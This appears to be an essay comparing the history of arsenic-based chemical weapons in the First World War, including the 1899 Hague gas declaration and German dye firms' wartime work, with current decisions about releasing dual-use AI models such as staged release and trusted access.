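# Arsenic-Based Chemical Weapons in World War I and the Release of Dual-Use AI

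## Arsenic chemistry, dual use and the question of release

Arsenic-based chemical weapons were among the poison gases of the First World War. Germany fired shells containing one of them, the irritant Clark I, from 1917. American chemists developed another, the blister agent lewisite, in 1918, too late to be used in the war. Both came from a branch of chemistry previously practised in dye works, drug laboratories and universities. Their history is relevant to a question that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face with each powerful new model, which is whether anyone should restrict a capability that can do both good and harm before the harm has appeared.

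The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 expert contributors, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for firm evidence. Nobody yet knows which error is larger for AI. For the arsenic weapons, by contrast, the outcome is on record, so we can ask what a cautious chemist, firm or government could have done in 1900 or 1910, and whether it would have helped.

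*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early study of AI risk, recommended this sort of comparison, with chemicals among its examples, and asked for lessons from bad regulation as well as good. Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cautions against borrowing too freely from other fields, because scientific fields differ so much that a habit of secrecy or openness that suits one may not suit AI.

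### Arsenic compounds before and during the war

An organoarsenical, or arsenical for short, is a compound in which arsenic is bonded to carbon. That bond can change how arsenic affects the body. In the nineteenth century, the German chemist Robert Bunsen found that one arsenical had little or no toxicity, though it was rich in arsenic. Antoine Béchamp made another in France in 1859. It was supposedly 40 to 50 times less poisonous than arsenic acid, and it was named Atoxyl because of that claim, according to the historical review *The development of drugs for treatment of sleeping sickness*. Chemists valued arsenicals because they could keep the arsenic, vary the rest of the molecule, and compare hundreds of related compounds.

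Physicians valued arsenic chemistry because of syphilis, which they routinely treated with mercury, itself quite toxic. Paul Ehrlich, a medical researcher in Frankfurt, had noticed that dyes stain some tissues and not others, and reasoned that a chemical might similarly attack a microbe and spare the patient. His chemist Alfred Bertheim made many variants of the arsenic compound Atoxyl. The James Lind Library's *Paul Ehrlich and studies of the effects of dyes on infectious organisms* recounts that two assistants tested one of them, number 606, and judged it useless. Ehrlich later had Sahachiro Hata repeat the work, and Hata found it better than every other drug they had tried. The dye company Hoechst put it on the market in 1910 as Salvarsan, and by the end of that year more than 20,000 patients had received some 65,000 doses.

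The drug could cause toxic reactions and deaths, and James McDonagh, a London surgeon with long experience of it, devoted whole chapters of his 1912 book to them. It was still highly regarded. In March 1913 a British reviewer of M. Nierenstein's monograph *Organische Arsenverbindungen und ihre Chemotherapeutische Bedeutung* (1913) wrote of the "supreme importance" of such advances to medicine.

The weapons acted on the body in two main ways. Irritant agents such as Clark I inflame the eyes, nose and throat and cause violent sneezing, coughing and vomiting. Blister agents such as lewisite quickly cause severe, painful inflammation and blistering, mainly of the skin, as the laboratory study *Dynamic Regulation of the Nexus Between Stress Granules, Roquin, and Regnase-1* describes.

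The main dates are these:

- 1854: Chemists settle the composition of cacodyl, the oldest known organoarsenical, first reported in 1760.
- 1859: Béchamp makes Atoxyl.
- 29 July 1899: Governments at The Hague agree not to use projectiles whose sole object is to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Arming All Sides' *Poison Gas* reproduces the wording.
- 1904: A chemistry thesis in the United States records the work from which lewisite will come.
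- 1905: Atoxyl proves active against the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, and Fritz Schaudinn and Erich Hoffmann identify the organism behind syphilis.
- 1907: Bertheim makes compound 606.
- 1909: The first patients receive it.
- 1910: Hoechst sells it as Salvarsan.
- August 1914: War breaks out and German drugs stop reaching Britain.
- 22 April 1915: German troops release chlorine, which contains no arsenic, at Ypres in Belgium. Fitzgerald (2008), in *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I*, puts the dead at more than 1,000 and calls it the first successful use of lethal chemical weapons on the battlefield.
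- July 1917: German artillery begins to fire Clark I, in shells with a Blue Cross marking.
- 1918: The US Army develops lewisite and a second arsenical, the irritant adamsite. Neither was ready in time for use in the war, according to the medical history *Arsenic*.
- 11 November 1918: The armistice ends the fighting.

A list like this makes the path from medicine to weapon look more predictable than it was. Ehrlich's staff failed to recognise the most important drug of the decade, although they had it on the shelf and were testing for the effect it had. They would hardly have done better at guessing which of several hundred related substances an army would want. Only a handful of arsenicals became weapons, and in hindsight it is easy to forget the rest, which an early restriction would also have covered.

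### Terms for describing a release

A technology is dual-use if people can use it for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Chlorine is the clearest wartime example, since cities disinfected their drinking water with it before the German army released it at Ypres. The term fits knowledge and factories better than finished weapons. Lewisite had no significant peaceful use in 1918, but the knowledge of how arsenicals behave, and the staff and factories that could make them, also served medicine. Anyone who proposes to restrict a dual-use capability has to say which of these the restriction would cover, whether knowledge, staff, factories or finished weapons.

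In AI, "release" usually refers to a trained model. The developer decides who may use the model, in what form and with what safeguards. Bengio and colleagues place the options on a scale and give examples. Google kept its Flamingo model entirely to itself. Midjourney lets people use version 7 of its image generator only through its own application. The Chinese company DeepSeek allowed anyone to download its R1 model.

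That makes R1 an open-weight model, meaning that its weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, are public. DeepSeek cannot recall it. A hosting site can delete its own copy, which will stop many casual users, but it cannot delete copies on other people's machines.

Staged release means widening access in steps, with a review between them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released gradually in 2019, as the standard example. More recently, Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model to only a handful of organisations because it considered no existing safeguard sufficient. Less than three months later, it released a model of the same class to the public with new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

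Under trusted access, a developer gives sensitive capabilities only to users it has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos. OpenAI began a similar scheme for security work in February 2026, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they passed verification checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

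People often confuse uplift with marginal risk. Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's ability to complete a task. Researchers might measure it by giving two groups of novices the same task, one group with a model and the internet and the other with only the internet, and comparing the results. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and publications already make possible. A model can give a novice a lot of uplift but carry little marginal risk if an equally good model is already free to download.

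OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, shows the difference between what a model can do and what its release adds. Before release, OpenAI tested it on troubleshooting and hands-on know-how in hazardous biology, and it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. That result is worrying on its own, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) records that other open-weight models of the time, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well. On that test, at least, the release added little. Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in risk can accumulate into a large one. Each new model joins the baseline against which the next developer measures, so every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing.

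### Five questions for every case

Five questions allow a fair comparison between a German dye works in 1917 and an AI company in 2026.

In 1899 diplomats could imagine gas shells, and every chemist knew that arsenic was poisonous, but nobody could tell from this which compound would matter or whose laboratory it would come from. The equivalent gap for AI is between a general fear that models will help attackers and a test result for the particular model awaiting release. Restrictions based only on general knowledge of a danger are possible, but they have to be broad, so they will catch a lot of harmless work.

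Who gave warnings, and did they reach anyone who could act on them? Warnings are easy to find once the outcome is known. A fair test also counts warnings of harms that never happened, because a government with a policy of heeding warnings would have acted on those too.

A single researcher, a company or a state may be able to withhold a capability at first, but as knowledge spreads, there tends to be nobody who can. German firms made about 90 per cent of the world's synthetic dyes before the war, but they had much less control over the knowledge than over the market. After Britain set aside the German drug patents in 1914, the British firm Burroughs Wellcome was making its own version of Salvarsan within weeks, which surprised Hoechst, according to the James Lind Library. Matching the quality of the original took longer, and British doctors argued for years over whether the copy was as safe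 and effective.

Whether withholding would have changed the outcome is the hardest of the five questions, because it asks about a history that did not happen. Fitzgerald attributes more than 1.3 million casualties and about 90,000 deaths to gases such as chlorine, phosgene and mustard gas. None of these three contains arsenic. Arming All Sides gives lower figures for the Western Front alone, half a million casualties and 25,000 deaths. On either count, even a perfect embargo on arsenicals would probably have left most of the harm in place, because the armies had other gases.

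Commey's model makes the same point about substitutes more exact. Suppose a developer withholds an AI model, and each group without it finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year. The average wait is then $1/\lambda$ years, and the chance that a group still has no substitute after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the model is worth $q$ to that group, immediate release adds $q e^{-\lambda t}$ to what the group could expect to have by then anyway. Commey sets $\lambda$ at 0.95 for well-equipped adversaries, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and at 0.70 for scattered defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software, an average wait of about 1.43 years. Over a one-year horizon, release then adds 39 per cent of the model's value to the adversaries and 50 per cent to the defenders, so withholding it would hold back the defenders more than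 the adversaries it was aimed at.

The rates are illustrative, and Commey does not conclude that release is better. Opportunists with no other route to the capability would gain nearly all of $q$ from an open release, and they are the group that a restriction stops most reliably. Each of the four policies in the model, from tight control to unrestricted publication, is best under some assumptions. The formula does show that the effect of withholding depends on how quickly each group could have got the same capability elsewhere. For wartime arsenicals, the groups were states with chemical industries, and Burroughs Wellcome's few weeks suggest how short the wait could be.

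Withholding a dual-use technology also deprives people of its benefits, and Britain's wartime loss of German drugs is a rough example. Britain had to build up its own manufacture of Salvarsan under pressure, with too few staff to test the product and too little clinical data to show that it equalled the German one. A ban on arsenical research before 1910 would have done far more harm, because it would have left syphilis patients with mercury. Restricting an AI model causes similar losses, though they are harder to count. Bengio and colleagues mention that open-weight models make it easier to adapt AI to minority languages that large developers neglect and to keep sensitive data on one's own computer.

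The decision to release then depends heavily on who has to prove what. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes releasing open-weight models in tiers, would allow openness only where someone can demonstrate that a release is sufficiently safe. In 1910 Ehrlich could show that Salvarsan worked and roughly how often it harmed patients, but he could not have shown that the chemistry behind it would never be useful to an army.

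## The 1899 ban on gas shells and the objection that it came too early

In 1854, during the Crimean War, the chemist Lyon Playfair proposed that Britain attack Russian forces with shells containing an arsenical from the cacodyl family. Playfair had trained in Germany under Justus Liebig, one of the leading chemists in Europe, and ran the science side of a government department. He used his connection to Prince Albert, Queen Victoria's husband, to press a range of ideas on the Ordnance, the office in charge of British weapons. Accounts differ on the target. Blatchford (2021), in *Lyon Playfair*, relies on a biography that includes Playfair's own notes and says the shells were meant to poison the crews of enemy ships at their guns. Joy, in *Historical Aspects of Medical Defense Against Chemical Warfare*, says the target was the Russian fort at Sevastopol.

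The British military rejected the plan because it considered it as bad as poisoning the enemy's water. Playfair thought this made no sense. Armies already filled shells with molten metal, which killed men horribly, and he could not see why a vapour that would kill them without suffering was any less legitimate. He predicted that chemistry would in time "lessen the suffering of combatants".

The objection was about honour and did not depend on whether the shell would work. Michael Faraday considered the practical question that August, when Sir Thomas Byam Martin consulted him about a separate scheme involving sulphur fumes. In *Faraday to Thomas Byam Martin 7 August 1854*, he wrote that the idea was correct in theory, since the fumes could disable or even kill, but that there was very little evidence on whether it was practicable at the scale required. A practical objection no longer holds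 once somebody makes the weapon work. The Admiralty had raised both kinds of objection in 1812, when it told Admiral Thomas Cochrane that a similar plan was impractical and against the rules of warfare.

In 1862 John Doughty of New York sent the US secretary of war a drawing of a chlorine shell and claimed, much as Playfair had, that it would make battles less bloody and more decisive. Historians have found no written reply. Stephenson's *Stink Vessels* reports threats to use "grand chemical agents" around Paris in the war of 1870–71. So the gas shell was an old idea by 1899, though no army had adopted it.

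### What governments agreed at The Hague

In August 1898, Tsar Nicholas II of Russia invited the powers to a conference, hoping to limit the growth of armaments. Few governments expected much of it, but none wanted to be the one that refused. Anderson, in *"Jacky" Fisher and the 1899 Hague Conference*, quotes George Goschen, the minister in charge of the British navy, who told the prime minister that the Russian proposals showed "the absurdity of the whole business". Goschen assumed that the talks would collapse and that every power would try to blame another. One of the eight points on the Russian agenda was a ban on new types of weapons.

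The conference opened on 18 May 1899. *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (Holls, 1900) describes it from inside the American delegation. The naval representatives almost unanimously rejected a Russian plan to cap the size of naval guns and the thickness of armour. A majority supported a proposal to stop building warships with rams, provided everyone agreed, but it failed when Germany, Austria-Hungary, Denmark, and Sweden and Norway declined. The ban on gas shells passed with only the United States voting against it, though Britain made its vote in favour conditional on unanimity.

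Governments kept their existing weapons and gave up one that nobody had. No general in 1899 had gas shells in his war plans and no manufacturer depended on orders for them, so they were easy to renounce. This is probably the best practical argument for acting early. But the ease of making such a promise means it is poor evidence of how a government will behave once keeping it becomes difficult.

The principle behind the ban was decades old. In a House of Lords debate in July 1868, a speaker maintained that civilised nations had always declined to use poisonous materials in war (Hansard, *HL Deb 23 July 1868 vol 193 cc1661-4*). Later that year, several powers agreed at St Petersburg to give up small explosive bullets in wars among themselves. That agreement covered a weapon that already existed, whereas the delegates at The Hague were trying to ban gas shells before they were developed. According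 to *Pain, medicine and the monitoring of war violence*, the Russian army had developed an explosive bullet in 1863 for destroying ammunition, and then a version that would explode on hitting a human body.

The result was Declaration IV,2, signed on 29 July 1899. The parties agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*). The ban applied only in wars between parties and lapsed as soon as a non-party joined either side. A government could withdraw with a year's notice. The parties could still study, manufacture and store gas shells, and nobody had a right of inspection.

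The declaration took effect in September 1900. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* connects it with two older and broader customs, against poison and against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Governments wrote both into the 1899 Hague Regulations on land warfare, as Articles 23(a) and 23(e), and kept them in the 1907 revision. Neither custom is limited to shells, which became important after Ypres.

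### Mahan's case for waiting

Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval expert at the conference, voted against the gas declaration in committee and recorded three reasons. First, nobody had yet put such a shell into practical use or tested one adequately, so the delegates would be voting without knowing whether it would be decisive or would injure men more than was necessary to disable them. Second, people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel and treacherous too, but everyone now used them without scruple, and gas might prove more or less merciful than existing weapons. Third, he thought it illogical to be tender about choking men with gas when everyone accepted that a navy might blow the bottom out of an ironclad at midnight and leave four or five hundred sailors to drown. Mahan concluded that people could "vote intelligently" only after somebody had successfully produced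 a gas shell.

This is a good argument, and more precise than most appeals to wait for evidence. Mahan wanted to know whether gas would be decisive and whether it would injure men needlessly. He did not claim that it was harmless, and he accepted that the answers might go against him. Joy also quotes a more self-interested statement, in which Mahan warned against hasty resolutions that would deprive the United States of means it might later use "with good results". No amount of testing will persuade a government to give up an option it wants to keep for its own advantage.

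Mahan was right that the weapon did not exist in 1899. The German chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915 provided the evidence he had asked for. By Joy's figures, which are somewhat lower than other estimates, the gas broke a force of 15,000 men, killing perhaps 800 and incapacitating another 2,500 to 3,000. The German command, which did not fully trust the new weapon, had no reserves ready to exploit the gap in the line. Gas frightened soldiers and mattered in particular battles for the rest of the war, but Joy judged that it was not strategically decisive and did not end the trench stalemate. By Mahan's own test, that counts in favour of the ban.

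The proof that gas worked came too late for a conference to use, however. By April 1915 the governments that would have had to vote were fighting one another, and by September the British were moving their own chlorine to the front. Mahan's plan depended on diplomats having time to meet and agree between the first proof that gas worked and its general adoption, but that interval lasted only about five months.

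Peacetime trials could in principle have supplied the evidence sooner. Mahan complained that no shell had "undergone adequate experiment", and a government could have run the experiments in 1905 and reported the results to the next conference. But a government that had run a successful trial would also have had a working weapon, and therefore a reason to vote against banning it.

His comparison with firearms and torpedoes held up less well, because those became ordinary weapons, while the condemnation of gas outlived the war and went into a series of later treaties. The evidence on whether gas is merciful is mixed and doesn't clearly support either side of the 1899 argument. Joy reports that about a quarter of gas casualties died in the period before armies had warning systems and soldiers routinely carried masks. For the war as a whole, Fitzgerald's totals imply that about 7 per cent of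 gas casualties died, and the totals in Arming All Sides imply 5 per cent. A defender of gas could cite the lower figures, but part of the improvement must have come from the masks.

The chemicals also differed widely. According to *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, phosgene killed a larger share of its victims than chlorine did, and people who had breathed it often seemed stable at first. Playfair's vapour that killed without suffering never appeared. Joy quotes an eyewitness who saw French soldiers stagger back from the line at Ypres blinded, coughing, purple in the face and unable to speak. The delegates would therefore have learned rather little from a trial of one gas shell in 1899 about the gases that armies used sixteen years later.

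The argument from the drowning sailors differs in that no later event could refute it. It applies Playfair's argument about molten metal to war at sea, and a newspaper writer had already tried to answer that argument in 1859, in a piece preserved by Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive. The writer admitted that an army which refused to poison twenty men on one occasion might have to shoot fifty or sixty more on another, but argued that the common disgust at certain methods was a gain for the world while it lasted, and at worst "a generous and not unfortunate inconsistency". On this view, a limit on warfare can be worth having even if nobody can explain why it falls exactly where it does.

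The newspaper writer conceded more than necessary. Both sides of that exchange assumed that gas would replace other ways of killing, so that each man gassed would be one fewer shot or drowned. In the First World War, armies used gas in addition to high explosive, so gas would not have saved Mahan's sailors from drowning.

### Crozier's warning and the wording of the ban

The only gas weapon the delegates could picture was a shell, so they wrote a rule about shells, which further supports Mahan's ignorance argument. Mahan's colleague Captain William Crozier, the army expert, explained at the same conference why rules of this sort fail, although he was talking about bullets.

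Most delegations wanted to prohibit bullets that expand in the body, and everyone understood that the target was the Dum Dum bullet, which British forces used in India. The committee's text specified how such a bullet was built. Crozier replied that a technical officer could keep inventing bullets indefinitely that were "desperately cruel" yet perfectly legal under it. A designer trying to avoid the forbidden class might even produce a less humane bullet than the one the committee had condemned. He said there was "always danger in attempting to cover a principle by the specification of details". He proposed instead to forbid any bullet that inflicted useless cruelty by going beyond what was needed to put a man out of action.

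His opponents answered that this was too vague and would leave little of the prohibition in place. The committee adopted its own text by twenty votes to two, with Britain and the United States against. When Crozier tried again before the full conference, the delegates decided by seventeen to eight not to vote on his amendment first, and they never voted on it. Holls, who was not neutral, was sure that the Americans and the British would eventually be vindicated.

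The opponents had a better point than Holls allowed. Britain liked the general wording partly because it believed that its own bullets passed the test. In a draft declaration, the British government maintained that it had chosen the least destructive bullet that would reliably stop a charging enemy, so that by definition the suffering was not unnecessary. If a rule forbids only needless cruelty and each government decides what it needs, a lawyer can get round the rule as easily as an engineer can get round a list of details. Crozier's remedy was to present an evidence-backed case to the government concerned and so win over that country's public, but this would be slow in peacetime and close to hopeless in a war.

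The gas declaration had the fault Crozier described, because it tied a broad principle to one device. The Allied governments quickly denounced the attack at Ypres as a flagrant violation of international law. According to Military Wiki, Germany answered that the Hague agreement had banned only chemical shells, and the chlorine at Ypres came from cylinders. Before the attack, when the Berlin chemist Fritz Haber proposed using cylinders, the High Command already interpreted the declaration as covering only shells made to deliver lethal gas.

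The German argument is correct about the wording of one sentence, because a cylinder standing in a trench is not a projectile, but it is a much weaker defence of the attack. If the declaration merely applied the older customs to "a particular instrument of warfare", as lagen.nu puts it, a different instrument could still break those customs. Germany had also accepted the rules against poison and unnecessary suffering. Lawyers could dispute whether the rule against poison had ever been meant for gas. Vec, in *Juridification, Politicization, and Circumvention of Law*, describes the political and legal debate that began after Ypres, in which the participants argued from the treaties and from centuries of doctrine about poisoned weapons.

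The words "sole object" gave governments another way around the declaration. A government could claim that the ban did not cover a shell that gave off gas but also did ordinary damage by exploding, because such a shell had two objects. The delegates may have chosen the phrase because ordinary explosives also give off harmful fumes, and nobody at The Hague intended to abolish artillery. But it made a shell's legality depend on what else was in it, however much poison it carried.

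The clause about non-parties became important in April 1917, when the United States, which had stayed outside the declaration that Mahan had opposed, entered the war. On a plain reading, this released every belligerent from the promise. By the time German artillery began firing the arsenical Clark I that July, the declaration no longer applied, even though the weapon was a shell of the kind the delegates of 1899 had imagined. Governments understandably wanted the clause, as none of them would wish to be bound while an enemy's ally was free. But it let a single country undo the agreement for all the others by staying out of it and then going to war.

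Poor drafting explains only part of the failure. Armies on both sides fired poison gas shells before April 1917, while the declaration still bound them, and no reading of the text could excuse the clearest cases. A better text would have deprived Germany of its excuse at Ypres, but it probably would not have stopped a command that thought it had found a way out of the trenches.

### What the ban achieved

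In the first eight months of the war, the armies that experimented with chemicals mostly used irritants, meant to drive men out of a position rather than kill them. French troops used tear gas grenades in 1914 and early 1915. German artillery fired irritant shells at the British near Neuve-Chapelle in October 1914 and tear gas shells at the Russians in January 1915. None of these weapons worked well. Cold weather was partly to blame in the attack on the Russians.

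The declaration probably had some influence on the choice of irritants. That choice fits the German reading of the declaration as a ban on lethal gas shells. It fits the wording less well, because "deleterious" means harmful, and a strict reading could cover tear gas shells too. A simpler possible explanation is that armies began with irritants because somebody had already developed them. Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas* describes how police had looked for less bloody ways to dislodge heavily armed bandits barricaded in buildings. Any restraint the declaration did produce ended when armies found that irritants were not much use.

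The ban's more important effect may have been to prevent an arms race in gas. There seems to have been no serious one before 1914, although the declaration left everyone free to prepare for gas warfare. Joy dates the German experimental work to late 1914, and notes that the United States had no organisation, equipment or trained staff for chemical warfare even in April 1917. According to *Gases in Modern Warfare* (1918), a reprinted editorial from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, gas had seemed so unlikely in 1914 that Allied forces scarcely believed the first reports of German preparations. Perhaps the ban discouraged armies from investing in a weapon they had promised not to use. Or perhaps they were not interested in the first place, which would also explain why they had been so willing to ban it. Either explanation would account for the apparent lack of an arms race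 in those fifteen years, and nothing in the record shows which is correct.

If the ban did help to keep gas out of military planning, it also left armies with no defence prepared against a gas attack. The troops at Ypres had no proper masks, and the British improvised their first ones from soaked pads held in place with millinery veiling. A ban on use without inspections protects people only as long as everyone obeys it, and it gives those who trust it a reason to neglect other precautions.

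The declaration survived as law, although The Trench, a site on chemical and biological disarmament, concludes that it "had not held up" in the war. ICRC's *Asphyxiating poisonous or other gases* places it first in a series of prohibitions that runs to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The later drafters defined the forbidden weapon by its purpose, which is closer to what Crozier had wanted for bullets. lagen.nu still lists the 1899 text as in force, with 60 parties. The Dutch Treaty Database records that Montenegro formally took on the declaration's obligations in 2007.

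The early ban also did not cause the loss of useful research that people usually fear from early restrictions. Mahan worried about losing a weapon, but medical research was not at risk because the parties had given up only one way of using chemicals in war. Ehrlich's laboratory developed Salvarsan while the declaration was in force in Germany. Because the ban was so narrow, it also did not prevent anyone from studying the same family of compounds for an army.

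## German dye and drug makers and the making of Clark I

In the summer of 1914, German dye and drug companies were the best equipped to study arsenicals for an army. They expected a short war in which they would sell the military little besides dye for uniforms. By the Armistice they had made about 8,000 tons of arsenical weapons.

### What the dye firms had in 1914

Half a dozen large German firms, grouped in two alliances, held nearly 90 per cent of the world dye market. Nearly all the dye factories and sales offices in Britain, France, Russia and the United States were also German. Together, the largest firms employed about a thousand chemists on dyes and drugs, who made and tested thousands of compounds to find the few worth selling. The plant suited this work because small changes in materials and conditions could give different products, including some of interest to an army.

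Chlorine was a disinfectant. Dye makers used phosgene, a deadly gas, as an intermediate in making several dyes. Höchst (also spelt Hoechst) sold Ehrlich's arsenical as a drug for syphilis. Companies had developed all three for civilian customers, so their dual use was unplanned.

The drug Salvarsan matters to the history of arsenic weapons because of what a company had to learn to make and test it. Salvarsan itself was never used as a weapon, unlike chlorine and phosgene, which the army used at the front unchanged and only needed in larger quantities.

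In 1898 Ehrlich's institute moved to Frankfurt, near the Höchst and Cassella dye works. From about 1903 the local companies' dyes and other products became his most promising source of possible medicines, according to AnimalResearch.info's *Paul Ehrlich hundred years of chemotherapy 1891 1991*. He also became close to August Laubenheimer, who had joined the pharmaceutical side of Höchst. The company already had experience with drugs. Industriepark Höchst, the business park now on the site, lists among the company's earlier products a diphtheria remedy made by Emil von Behring's process, the anaesthetic Novocaine in 1905 and the hormone Suprarenin in 1906.

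Ehrlich released Salvarsan cautiously because doctors had tested Robert Koch's supposed wonder drug, tuberculin, unsystematically, with disastrous results. According to the James Lind Library, he chose a small group of doctors in Germany, Russia and Italy, advised them on doses and on which patients to treat, and had them keep careful records. By November 1910 Höchst was making 12,000 to 14,000 ampoules a day, but Ehrlich still gave only small amounts to the many doctors who asked, and only after further tests in his own laboratory. When the drug went on general sale, the British journal *The Hospital* noted in *Dioxydiamidoarsenobenzol* (1911) that the same firm had supplied all the material for the trials, and took this as a guarantee of proper preparation.

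In modern terms this was a careful staged release. It dealt with risks Ehrlich could foresee, such as wrong doses and bad batches, but it did not limit the skills behind the drug, and the drug's success gave Höchst good reason to employ more people with those skills. Salvarsan remained the usual treatment for syphilis until penicillin replaced it, although Distillations' *Early Solution* notes that it worked less well in late-stage patients and that the powder was unstable in air and awkward to prepare.

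Höchst and Bayer, another large dye firm, had also built laboratories to test how new compounds affected the body, and they had physicians who would carry out trials. Drug companies need such tests partly to discard substances that are too harmful to sell, but the same tests can be used to find harmful substances. Switching to that purpose required new instructions to the staff but very little new equipment.

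### Idle plant and the first irritants

The dye firms lost most of their customers when Germany banned dye exports at the outbreak of war and the tightening British blockade then cut them off from most of their foreign markets. Johnson (2013), in *A Suffocating Nature*, describes how they kept selling stock already outside Germany to buyers in countries such as the United States, Spain and China. They could not replace Britain and France, which had bought their products and supplied them with raw materials. The army also took many of their workers, including more than 8,000 from the dye maker BASF. The firms still had expensive plant and many trained chemists, but too little work for either.

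In August 1914 the Prussian War Ministry made its first request to the leading dye companies, asking them to make explosives. They refused because their plants lacked the safeguards that insurance rules required, but they agreed to supply nitrates, a raw material for explosives that was close to what they already sold. Chemical weapons suited them better because the companies could make them in their existing plants.

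In September, Max Bauer, an officer at the Supreme Army Command, probably suggested chemical weapons to its chief, Erich von Falkenhayn. Falkenhayn set up a committee of scientists, industrialists and officers. *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I* (Friedrich and James, 2017) lists the physical chemist Walther Nernst and Carl Duisberg, the director of Bayer, among the committee's members. By October, Duisberg at Bayer and Albrecht Schmidt at Höchst were experimenting with irritants, which they thought the Hague declaration allowed.

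The German navy had tried tear gas shells in 1906, the army had run secret experiments of its own, and Schmidt had once tried to sell the navy a machine for making artificial fog. Joy dates the start of German experimental work to late 1914, which is a little late given these earlier attempts, though they produced nothing usable.

Duisberg developed the first irritant himself and once claimed that Bayer could make 100,000 kilograms of it a month. The army prepared 3,000 experimental shells containing it for the failed trial near Neuve-Chapelle. The chemist Hans Tappen, whose brother served at the Supreme Command, proposed the stronger eye irritant that later failed against the Russians.

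Idle capacity helps explain why Duisberg offered a hundred tons a month of a substance that had not yet worked in battle. A company with full order books would probably have wanted better evidence before committing its plant, but much of Bayer's plant would otherwise have gone unused in 1914.

### The choice of chlorine

After these failures, Falkenhayn asked for substances that would "incapacitate permanently", and Fritz Haber, who had by then joined the committee, proposed chlorine.

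Haber directed the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry and Electrochemistry in Dahlem, near Berlin. German factories used the process he had discovered for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air to replace the nitrates that the blockade had cut off. In the first months of the war his institute looked for other substitutes, and his colleagues Gerhard Just and Otto Sackur found a new engine antifreeze that saved about 400 tons a month of a chemical needed for explosives. Gas appealed to Haber partly because it could replace conventional munitions that were running short.

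In December 1914 Just and Sackur were working with an arsenical from the cacodyl family, which Playfair had wanted to use in the Crimean War. It exploded, Sackur was killed and Just lost a hand. Haber had left the room shortly before. Friedrich and James date the accident to 17 December and say that the chemists were trying to improve the existing irritant shells. Johnson dates it to 14 December and places it among Germany's first tests of lethal agents, made on the recommendation of the chemist Emil Fischer. On either account, the institute dropped the compound. The German army made little use of arsenicals until 1917.

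Duisberg preferred phosgene to chlorine because it is several times more toxic. Haber objected that German troops did not have enough good masks to advance safely behind it, and that chlorine was the only gas Germany had in sufficient quantity. Johnson puts German output of liquid chlorine at about 40 tons a day, against one ton a day in Britain, though other estimates put the ratio nearer ten to one. The first lethal gas that Germany used on a large scale was therefore chlorine, which its firms already made in bulk for bleaches and dyes.

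Haber wanted 700 tons of chlorine for the attack at Ypres in April 1915 and received 150. The troops who were to release it moved to the front posing as disinfection crews. Johnson cites German estimates of about 200 dead and French estimates of about 625. Fitzgerald puts the figure at more than 1,000, and Allied newspapers reported 5,000.

In about seven months after Bauer's suggestion, the Germans tried two irritants, lost a chemist to a third substance and carried out a large attack with a fourth. They didn't need a new branch of industry to make any of the substances they used in the field, and a government starting without dye works could hardly have moved so fast.

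### Haber's institute

The Kaiser promoted Haber to captain after Ypres. At the end of April the Supreme Command asked him to develop defences against gas, since it now expected the enemy to use gas too. His institute's great expansion began with this work. The first complete new masks reached the troops in September 1915, and by the end of January 1916 the whole Western Front had them.

In November 1915 Friedrich Kerschbaum, who had been Haber's technical assistant, set up a department to study enemy gases, find defences against them and develop new ones. It made sense to combine these tasks because chemists needed to know which gases might come next, both to protect soldiers and to choose gases to attack with. Later in the war, the mask departments tested their prototypes against the new poisons from Kerschbaum's department.

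According to Friedrich and James, more than half of the institute's spending in 1915 was for military purposes, and by February 1916 it worked almost entirely for the army, which paid all the costs. In the autumn of 1916 it had 77 scientific staff and more than 100 others. Early in 1917 it came under direct military command, and by September it had about 1,500 people in ten departments, roughly 150 of them scientists and engineers. The total reached 2,000 by the end of the war. Most of the employees were women.

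The Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran the institute, and the Koppel Foundation, which had funded it, made only muted complaints about its new purpose. When the buildings were full, Haber's staff took over rooms in neighbouring institutes. The physicist Lise Meitner, who worked in one of these institutes, recalled that Haber's staff "treated us like conquered territory".

Despite this effort, the institute seems to have discovered little. Haber told Allied investigators after the war that chemists had made and studied all the important toxic substances before 1914, and that research on them had made no systematic progress. Richard Willstätter, who had developed filters for the German masks, told them that he did not consider the institute's work on new compounds particularly serious. Both men had reason to play down their work to the victors. But Friedrich and James report that later historians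 have been almost as dismissive, and part of the work in Kerschbaum's department was searching the existing chemical literature.

The irritant adamsite is a partial exception. Heinrich Wieland made it at the institute in 1917 or 1918. The US Army developed the same compound in 1918, so secrecy would not have kept it from either side.

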